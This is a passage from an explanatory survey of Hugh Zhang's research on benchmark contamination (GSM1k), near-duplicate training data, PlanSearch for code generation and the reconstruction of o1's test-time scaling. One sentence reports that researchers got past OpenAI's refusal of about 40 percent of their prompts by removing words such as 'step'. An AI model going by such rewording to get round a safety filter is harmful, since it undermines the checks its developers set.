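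The outliers also show that contamination and overfitting don't always occur together. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps between its GSM8k and GSM1k scores but assigned the GSM8k questions a relatively low likelihood. Its developers trained it with a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps, and Zhang and his coauthors suspect that this leaked GSM8k's solution methods but not the questions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their public training data contains several GSM8k problems and they assigned the test a high likelihood.

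Zhang and his coauthors suggested two other ways a model could overfit to a benchmark without seeing its questions. Developers might collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or they might save several versions of a model during training and release the one that scores best on it. In the second case, some of the chosen version's advantage would come from luck on those particular questions and would disappear on new ones.

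The authors considered two explanations for why frontier models showed no gap. Their developers may filter training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough that having seen the questions hardly matters. The authors leaned toward the second because Mistral Large had no gap while Mistral's smaller models did, and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. This evidence is weak, since the smaller models' gaps were mostly within the noise.

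Later researchers have been more cautious about the cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, concludes that the study doesn't rule out every explanation other than contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists imperfect matching and GSM8k's characteristic wording as possible causes, and proposes checking the match by training a simple classifier to tell the two tests apart using superficial features of the questions. If the classifier did no better than chance, the result would support the match. This is a stricter test than asking people to find the odd one out, because a model may pick up on patterns that people don't notice.

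Errors in GSM8k's answers are probably a smaller problem. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems from the test set, or about 2 percent. GSM1k is probably cleaner, since its makers discarded every problem on which two solvers disagreed. A model that had memorized nothing would then do slightly worse on GSM8k than on GSM1k, so these errors would make overfitting look smaller than it is.

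### Changing the numbers in old questions

A cheaper way to get new questions is to change the names and numbers in old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most models did worse on the new versions. This method keeps the reasoning almost identical, which isn't guaranteed with GSM1k, but it covers only a small part of the range of possible grade-school problems.

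The statistics are disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues found a significant difference between the original score and the 50 new scores for nearly every model, but their test treated the original score as exact. A score of 80 percent on 100 questions can have a standard error of up to 4 points, so a model that got lucky on the original questions would seem to get worse on the new ones. Other researchers raised this objection, and Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive significance testing would add little to their main point. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluates the comparison with a statistical model that accounts for differences between individual questions. It also measures the effect of large numbers separately, so that harder arithmetic isn't mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

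*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also changed the numbers but counted only errors of logic, not arithmetic. On the changed questions, errors rose by 6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, but only about 1 for GPT-4o. This broadly agrees with GSM1k. But Phi-3 Mini's errors fell by 2 points, which is another reason to doubt that the whole Phi family had memorized GSM8k.

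### Near-duplicates and corrected scores

GSM1k can also miss a kind of contamination that raises scores on both tests. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for questions that matched benchmark items in substance but not in wording. They found at least one such question for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76 percent of CodeForces problems. Developers' standard filters look mainly for shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of these near-duplicates.

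The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86–88 percent on both halves, including the one it hadn't trained on. It didn't improve on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because it was scoring close to chance there.

In a more realistic experiment, the team included four near-duplicates of each chosen question per 10,000 training examples. On the other half of MuSR, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained without the near-duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version trained without them got worse during training.

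GSM1k resembles the half of MuSR that the models hadn't trained on, because its makers tried to make it indistinguishable from GSM8k. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't run this experiment on GSM8k, but if the effect also holds there, a developer who trained a model on many GSM8k-style problems could raise its scores on both tests without creating a gap between them. The lack of a gap for frontier models is therefore good evidence that they hadn't just memorized GSM8k's answers, but much weaker evidence that they reason equally well about other kinds of problems.

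Developers can get more direct evidence because they control the training data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that they deliberately add some test questions at known rates. The developer can use these to learn what a memorized question looks like in that model, estimate how likely it is that the model memorized each of the others, and adjust the score. One of their methods replaces each result with

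m × q + (1 − m) × y,

where m is the probability that the model memorized the question, q is the estimated chance that it would have been right anyway, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers correctly, with m at 0.9 and q at 0.6. The question then counts as 0.64 of a correct answer instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues tested this in simulations with two models that differed only in whether their training data included test questions. Ten planted examples were enough to calibrate a simple memorization detector. The detectors were nearly perfect for questions the model had seen at least 64 times, but barely better than guessing for those it had seen once. Outsiders can't use the method, so they still need tests like GSM1k.

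### Keeping a test private

Zhang thinks public tests end up in training data, so the makers of a benchmark should keep it private but commit to a release date. He had suggested a similar dated delay for GPT-2. But other researchers can't check a private test's questions, and testing a closed model still reveals them to its developer. The team kept some extra problems out of GSM1k in case the main set leaked this way. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench doesn't need secrecy because it dates its problems, so researchers can test a model on ones published after the model was trained.

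Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k once three open models from different lineages scored 95 percent, or by a fixed date if that came first. One version of the paper set the date at the end of 2025 and another at June 2025. The questions are now public on Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset page, in files that seem to date from around March 2025, so Scale AI probably released them before both dates, although the files may have been private at first. The page for the evaluation code, *gsm1k eval*, still lists only 50 examples as public.

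By then, the test was too easy for the best models. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used GSM1k and had people read the models' answers, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first with 96.6 percent. Only one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had passed 95 percent when Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025. Some scores changed a lot when people read the answers. Claude 3 Opus went from 82.5 to 95.2 percent on GSM1k because the automatic scorer had rejected correct answers in the wrong format. It rose by a similar amount on GSM8k, so the gap between its two scores stayed close to zero.

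Zhang also co-authored *Humanity's Last Exam* (*Nature*, 2026), which he describes on his website as "a frontier AI benchmark." The paper has more than 1,100 authors, so it is weak evidence of his own views on testing.

Scale AI had a commercial interest in the GSM1k results. It sells data and evaluations, and a study showing that free public tests are unreliable makes private, professionally written ones look more valuable. That is a reason to check the work, which the released code and questions make possible. The published results are also more moderate than a sales pitch might be, since they show little overfitting in the best models and the largest drop got smaller with revision.

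## Getting more from a model at answer time: PlanSearch and the o1 reconstruction

GSM1k scored models on one answer per question. Zhang has also studied how much models improve when they use more test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering a question.

Zhang's first paper on the subject, written with his PhD adviser, was *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023). They taught a model with 582 million parameters to add long numbers, partly by training it on its own answers. They started with correct sums of numbers up to 6 digits long, generated by a script. Some examples had just the answer, and others had a chain of thought, meaning written-out intermediate steps. Models that write out steps can handle sums slightly longer than those they have practiced, so Zhang and Parkes had the model work out 7-digit sums this way, trained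 it to give the same answers directly, and moved on to 8 digits. They took the majority answer from five attempts and threw out any sum where a + b and b + a came out different, but never checked the answers against the correct ones. The loop ran for 22 rounds and failed at 29 digits because errors had built up. Without writing out steps, the final model could add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 88 percent at 30 digits and zero from 35. Addition is an unusually easy place to try this because swapping the numbers gives a simple way to catch errors, and Zhang and Parkes said they were far from showing that models can teach themselves in general.

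### Repeated sampling and pass@k

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is repeated sampling, which means asking a model the same question many times and keeping all the answers. It suits programming well because a computer can run every program against a set of tests. Researchers score it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

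pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers don't know p, so they generate n programs, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct program. With 10 programs, 2 of them correct, and 3 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

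A model that solves few problems on a single attempt can solve nearly all of them over many attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano et al., 2024) illustrates this with a made-up benchmark of three problems. One model solves them 0.1, 70 and 90 percent of the time, for an average (pass@1) of 53 percent. The other solves them 5, 10 and 25 percent of the time, for a pass@1 of 13 percent. After 200 attempts at each problem, the second model has almost certainly solved all three, but the first has only an 18 percent chance of having solved its hardest one, so its pass@200 is about 73 percent.

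Evan Wang, then at Scale AI and Caltech, was first author of the PlanSearch paper, and Zhang was last author. They argued that repeated sampling wastes most of its attempts because the programs tend to share one idea. If that idea is wrong, the model repeats the same mistake 200 times with small changes to the code. Zhang had measured the same lack of diversity in generated text five years earlier. The team attributed much of the problem to post-training, the later stage of training that turns a "base" model into a chatbot, because it usually favors a single good answer.

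Their comparison of base and chat models partly supports this. On LiveCodeBench, the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved far fewer problems than the chat version on one attempt but overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The base versions of two Llama models didn't overtake their chat versions on LiveCodeBench, but all three base models did on two easier benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

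### Is the idea the hard part?

Wang and colleagues ran two experiments with GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench to find out whether models fail because they have the wrong idea or because they can't turn a good idea into code.

In one experiment, they gave the model hints taken from correct solutions. They kept only the problems that GPT-4o had solved at least once in 1,000 attempts. A language model then described a correct program for each in plain English, using from about ten tokens to many hundreds. GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with even a ten-token hint, and better still with longer ones. The short hints are more convincing evidence, because a description of several hundred tokens can give away nearly the whole program.

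In the other experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five plans for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs for each plan. The team had left out problems that the model always or never solved. Many problems had middling solve rates across all their plans, but the rates for individual plans were closer to 0 or 100 percent, so the model's success depended mostly on which plan it followed.

Splitting results into smaller groups inevitably spreads them out somewhat. But with 25 programs per plan, the standard error of a solve rate is at most 10 points, which is too small to push middling rates to both extremes, so the plans clearly mattered a great deal. Some correct plans may also have been easier to code than others, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of a plan's correctness.

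### How PlanSearch works

PlanSearch makes a model try many different ideas before it writes any code:

1. The model reads the problem and writes several observations, usually three to six. These are hints such as "use binary search" or "return False if the array is empty."
2. The program forms every subset of at most two observations, including the empty subset.
3. For each subset, the model reads the problem again with those observations and derives new, second-order observations from them.
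4. The program again forms every subset of at most two of the new observations.
5. For each resulting combination, the model writes a plan in plain English.
6. The program tells the model that the plan is wrong and has it write a criticism and a second plan.
7. The model turns each plan into pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and then into Python.

Four observations give one empty subset, four single observations and six pairs, or 11 subsets. If each subset leads to four new observations, there are 11 × 11 = 121 plans, and the second plans double this to 242 programs. With five observations each time, the total would be 512. Actual runs usually produced 300 to 400 programs.

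Nobody checks whether the observations are true, and many are false. A false observation leads to some wasted programs, but it may also move the model away from its usual approach. The criticism in step 6 works similarly, since the model has to assume its plan is wrong even when it's right.

Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, again with GPT-4o-mini. The second level of observations helped once there were more than about 50 attempts. The limit on subset size made little difference. Together, the plans, criticism and pseudocode improved results only slightly over writing code straight from the observations.

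### Results on LiveCodeBench

The main test used LiveCodeBench problems published between May and September 2024, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended in April. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. In IdeaSearch, a simpler method, the model writes one plan and a fresh copy of the model turns it into code.

| Model | One attempt | 200 repeated samples | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch |
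|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

Claude solved 40.3 percent of the problems on one attempt, 55.6 percent with 200 repeated samples and 77.0 percent with PlanSearch. The abstract compares the 77.0 percent with the best scores by any of the four ordinary models, which were 41.4 percent on one attempt (DeepSeek-Coder-V2) and 60.6 percent with 200 samples (GPT-4o). PlanSearch's advantage over repeated sampling is 16 points in that comparison and 21 points when both scores are Claude's.

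Much of that advantage comes from the simpler step of writing a plan first. IdeaSearch alone gave Claude almost 15 of the 21 points, and it accounted for more than half of the improvement in each of the other three ordinary models. The baseline was also rather weak, because the prompt for repeated sampling told the model to return only a program, so it couldn't write out any reasoning first. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning before coding rather than from more varied ideas. Reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since IdeaSearch also did somewhat better than a standard chain-of-thought prompt.

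PlanSearch often lowered the chance that any single program was right, especially for Claude, probably because spreading attempts over many ideas leaves fewer for the model's best guess. On LiveCodeBench, PlanSearch didn't clearly beat repeated sampling until about four attempts.

A user also needs some way to find the correct program among the wrong ones. Pass@200 counts a problem as solved if any one of 200 programs passes all the tests, including hidden ones. After discarding programs that failed the few public tests that come with each problem, PlanSearch needed only 20 submissions per problem to solve 77.1 percent of the problems. But someone still has to grade those 20 submissions, and most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with tests.

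PlanSearch also generates more tokens per program, about 1,428 compared with 244 for repeated sampling, so 200 programs take roughly 286,000 tokens instead of 49,000. When Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens, PlanSearch began to outperform repeated sampling at around 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for about 7 PlanSearch programs or 41 ordinary samples.

### The diversity score

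Because entropy doesn't distinguish new ideas from new wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether pairs of programs used the same idea. The score for a problem is

D = 1 − (number of pairs with the same idea) / C(n, 2),

where C(n, 2) is the number of pairs among n programs. They compared up to 40 programs per problem, or 780 pairs, and averaged the scores over the benchmark. If every program uses the same idea, D is 0, and if every one uses a different idea, D is 1. A large set of programs split evenly between two ideas scores about 0.5. The authors describe D as the chance that two randomly chosen programs are similar, but this is a slip, since the formula gives the chance that they differ.

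Models and methods with a higher D gained more from going from 1 attempt to 200. The team concluded that diversity can accurately predict the benefit of search. The correlation is strong on their chart, but part of it comes from measuring the benefit as a percentage of the pass@1 score. PlanSearch tends to lower pass@1, and that alone makes the gain look bigger. For example, reaching 77 percent is a 93 percent gain from a pass@1 score of 40 percent, but a 157 percent gain from 30 percent. Plotting D against the pass@200 score would have been a cleaner test.

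### o1 changes the comparison

OpenAI introduced o1 on September 12, 2024, the same month as PlanSearch. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering. o1 did this without the prompting that PlanSearch used to get extra reasoning from ordinary models.

The smaller o1-mini solved 69.5 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems on one attempt, more than GPT-4o-mini did with 200 PlanSearch programs and about the same as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did with 200. With only one attempt, nobody had to pick out the right program afterward. Adding PlanSearch to o1-mini raised its pass@200 only from 90.8 to 91.3 percent. Wang and colleagues suggested that combining two kinds of search brings diminishing returns and that such a high score leaves little room to improve. Both explanations seem right, which makes this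 a poor test of whether PlanSearch could help reasoning models on harder problems. The team also had to use a reduced form of the method, because OpenAI's system refused about 40 percent of the prompts until they removed words such as "step" and dropped the pseudocode stage.

The 2024 abstract had stated that scaling computation at answer time "has not yet yielded analogous gains" to scaling training. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) accordingly changed this to "only recently began to yield analogous gains" in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, the version published at the ICLR conference. Both versions say that better diversity should come from post-training, with o1 as the example. They had also proposed training a model on PlanSearch's successful plans, so that it would find them on the first attempt. This resembles what Zhang and Parkes had done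 with addition, except that tests would confirm which answers were right.

### Reconstructing o1's scaling chart

OpenAI's announcement included a chart in which o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose steadily with test-time compute, but the compute axis had no numbers. Later that month, Zhang and Celia Chen tried to reconstruct the relationship using o1-mini through OpenAI's public API.

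They tested it on 30 AIME problems. The API had no setting for how long the model should think, so they requested a specific number of tokens in the prompt. The model used about eight times as many as they requested, but asking for more made it think longer, and they could plot accuracy against the tokens it actually used. They also used majority voting, in which the model answers a problem many times and the most common answer is used. Accuracy under voting leveled off near 70 percent at about 2¹⁷ (131,072) tokens per problem. The project cost about $50.

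Majority voting levels off because the correct answer has to be the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, extra votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win. Pass@k doesn't have this limit because it requires only one correct answer, so more attempts can only help.

Zhang cautioned that the project was not a replication of OpenAI's result. He and Chen had a different model and could only nudge its thinking time. The test also had just 30 problems, so each was worth 3.3 points. He expected longer thinking to work better than voting. His website still lists test-time compute among his main interests, but it lists no later work on how reasoning models scale.

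### Longer thinking against more votes

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere soon tested this more directly in *s1* (2025), with a model whose thinking time they could control. The team included Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, Zhang's coauthors on HUSE. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. They could shorten the model's thinking by cutting it off and having it answer, or lengthen it by blocking its attempt to stop and adding the word "Wait," after which it often rechecked its work.

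Accuracy on 30 AIME problems from 2024 rose clearly as the model thought for longer. Making it continue past the point where it would have stopped raised accuracy from 50 to 57 percent, after which accuracy flattened. Blocking too many attempts to stop could send the model into repetitive loops. The gain from 50 to 57 percent is much weaker evidence than the rest of the curve, because it amounts to two more problems solved. In another comparison on the same 30 problems, a difference of 3 points had a 95 percent confidence interval from −13 to 20.

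The s1 team also found that the original Qwen model couldn't catch up with s1 by voting over as many as 64 answers, and took this as evidence that longer thinking works better than voting. But s1 had extra training that the original model didn't, so the comparison mixes the effect of thinking longer with the effect of learning to reason. A fairer comparison used s1 for both methods and was less favorable to Zhang's prediction. When the team asked s1 for up to 512 reasoning steps, it exceeded its context window on 12 of the 30 problems and accuracy dropped sharply. Running 16 attempts in parallel and combining them continued to help beyond that point, especially when a second model scored the steps along the way. Longer thinking seems to be the better use of computation up to a limit, after which parallel attempts can add further gains.

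Like Zhang and Chen, Muennighoff and colleagues had trouble with requests for a specific length. Their model couldn't reliably count tokens, even after training, and stayed within the limit in only two of five settings. A general instruction to think for a long time worked better. When they sampled answers until one fit a length limit, the shorter answers were more often right, probably because the model writes more when it has gone wrong and has to backtrack. A chart of accuracy against length can therefore be misleading unless the researchers control the length themselves.

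A larger search budget can also lower accuracy. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues saw this on GSM8K when they applied tree search in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to language models. They fixed the problem without retraining the model by changing how the search chose which branches to explore. Wang and colleagues had suggested using this family of methods to improve PlanSearch, which explores every branch equally, so the choice of search rule would matter there too.

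### The price of a straight line

Charts like OpenAI's usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the amount of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this makes progress look better than it is. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, going from 50 to 80 percent takes a thousand times as much.

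Ord pointed out that repeated sampling also produces nearly straight lines between about 20 and 80 percent, so the shape of o1's curve can't show that o1 does better than repeated sampling. He guessed that it did, but thought OpenAI's published data gave little evidence for it. He wanted developers to plot new methods and repeated sampling on one chart, at overlapping costs. The PlanSearch team's comparison at equal token counts does roughly this. Zhang and Chen's reconstruction at least put numbers on the axis OpenAI had left blank, and it showed where voting stopped helping.

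By 2026, leading models routinely used extra computation at answer time. The online textbook chapter *Reasoning Models and Test-Time Compute* describes essentially every frontier model released through 2025 as relying on it, and lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) contrast reasoning models with earlier ones, for which a ChatGPT query cost less than a cent. OpenAI's mathematics olympiad team increased thinking time from seconds to hours, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. This fits Zhang's expectation about longer thinking. Longer thinking also makes models slower to evaluate.

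Cost is still a problem. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that 100 times more compute at answer time improves scores about as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He concluded that most further gains from this kind of training would require models to write far more reasoning tokens. Developers pay for training once, but those extra tokens would raise the cost of every answer.
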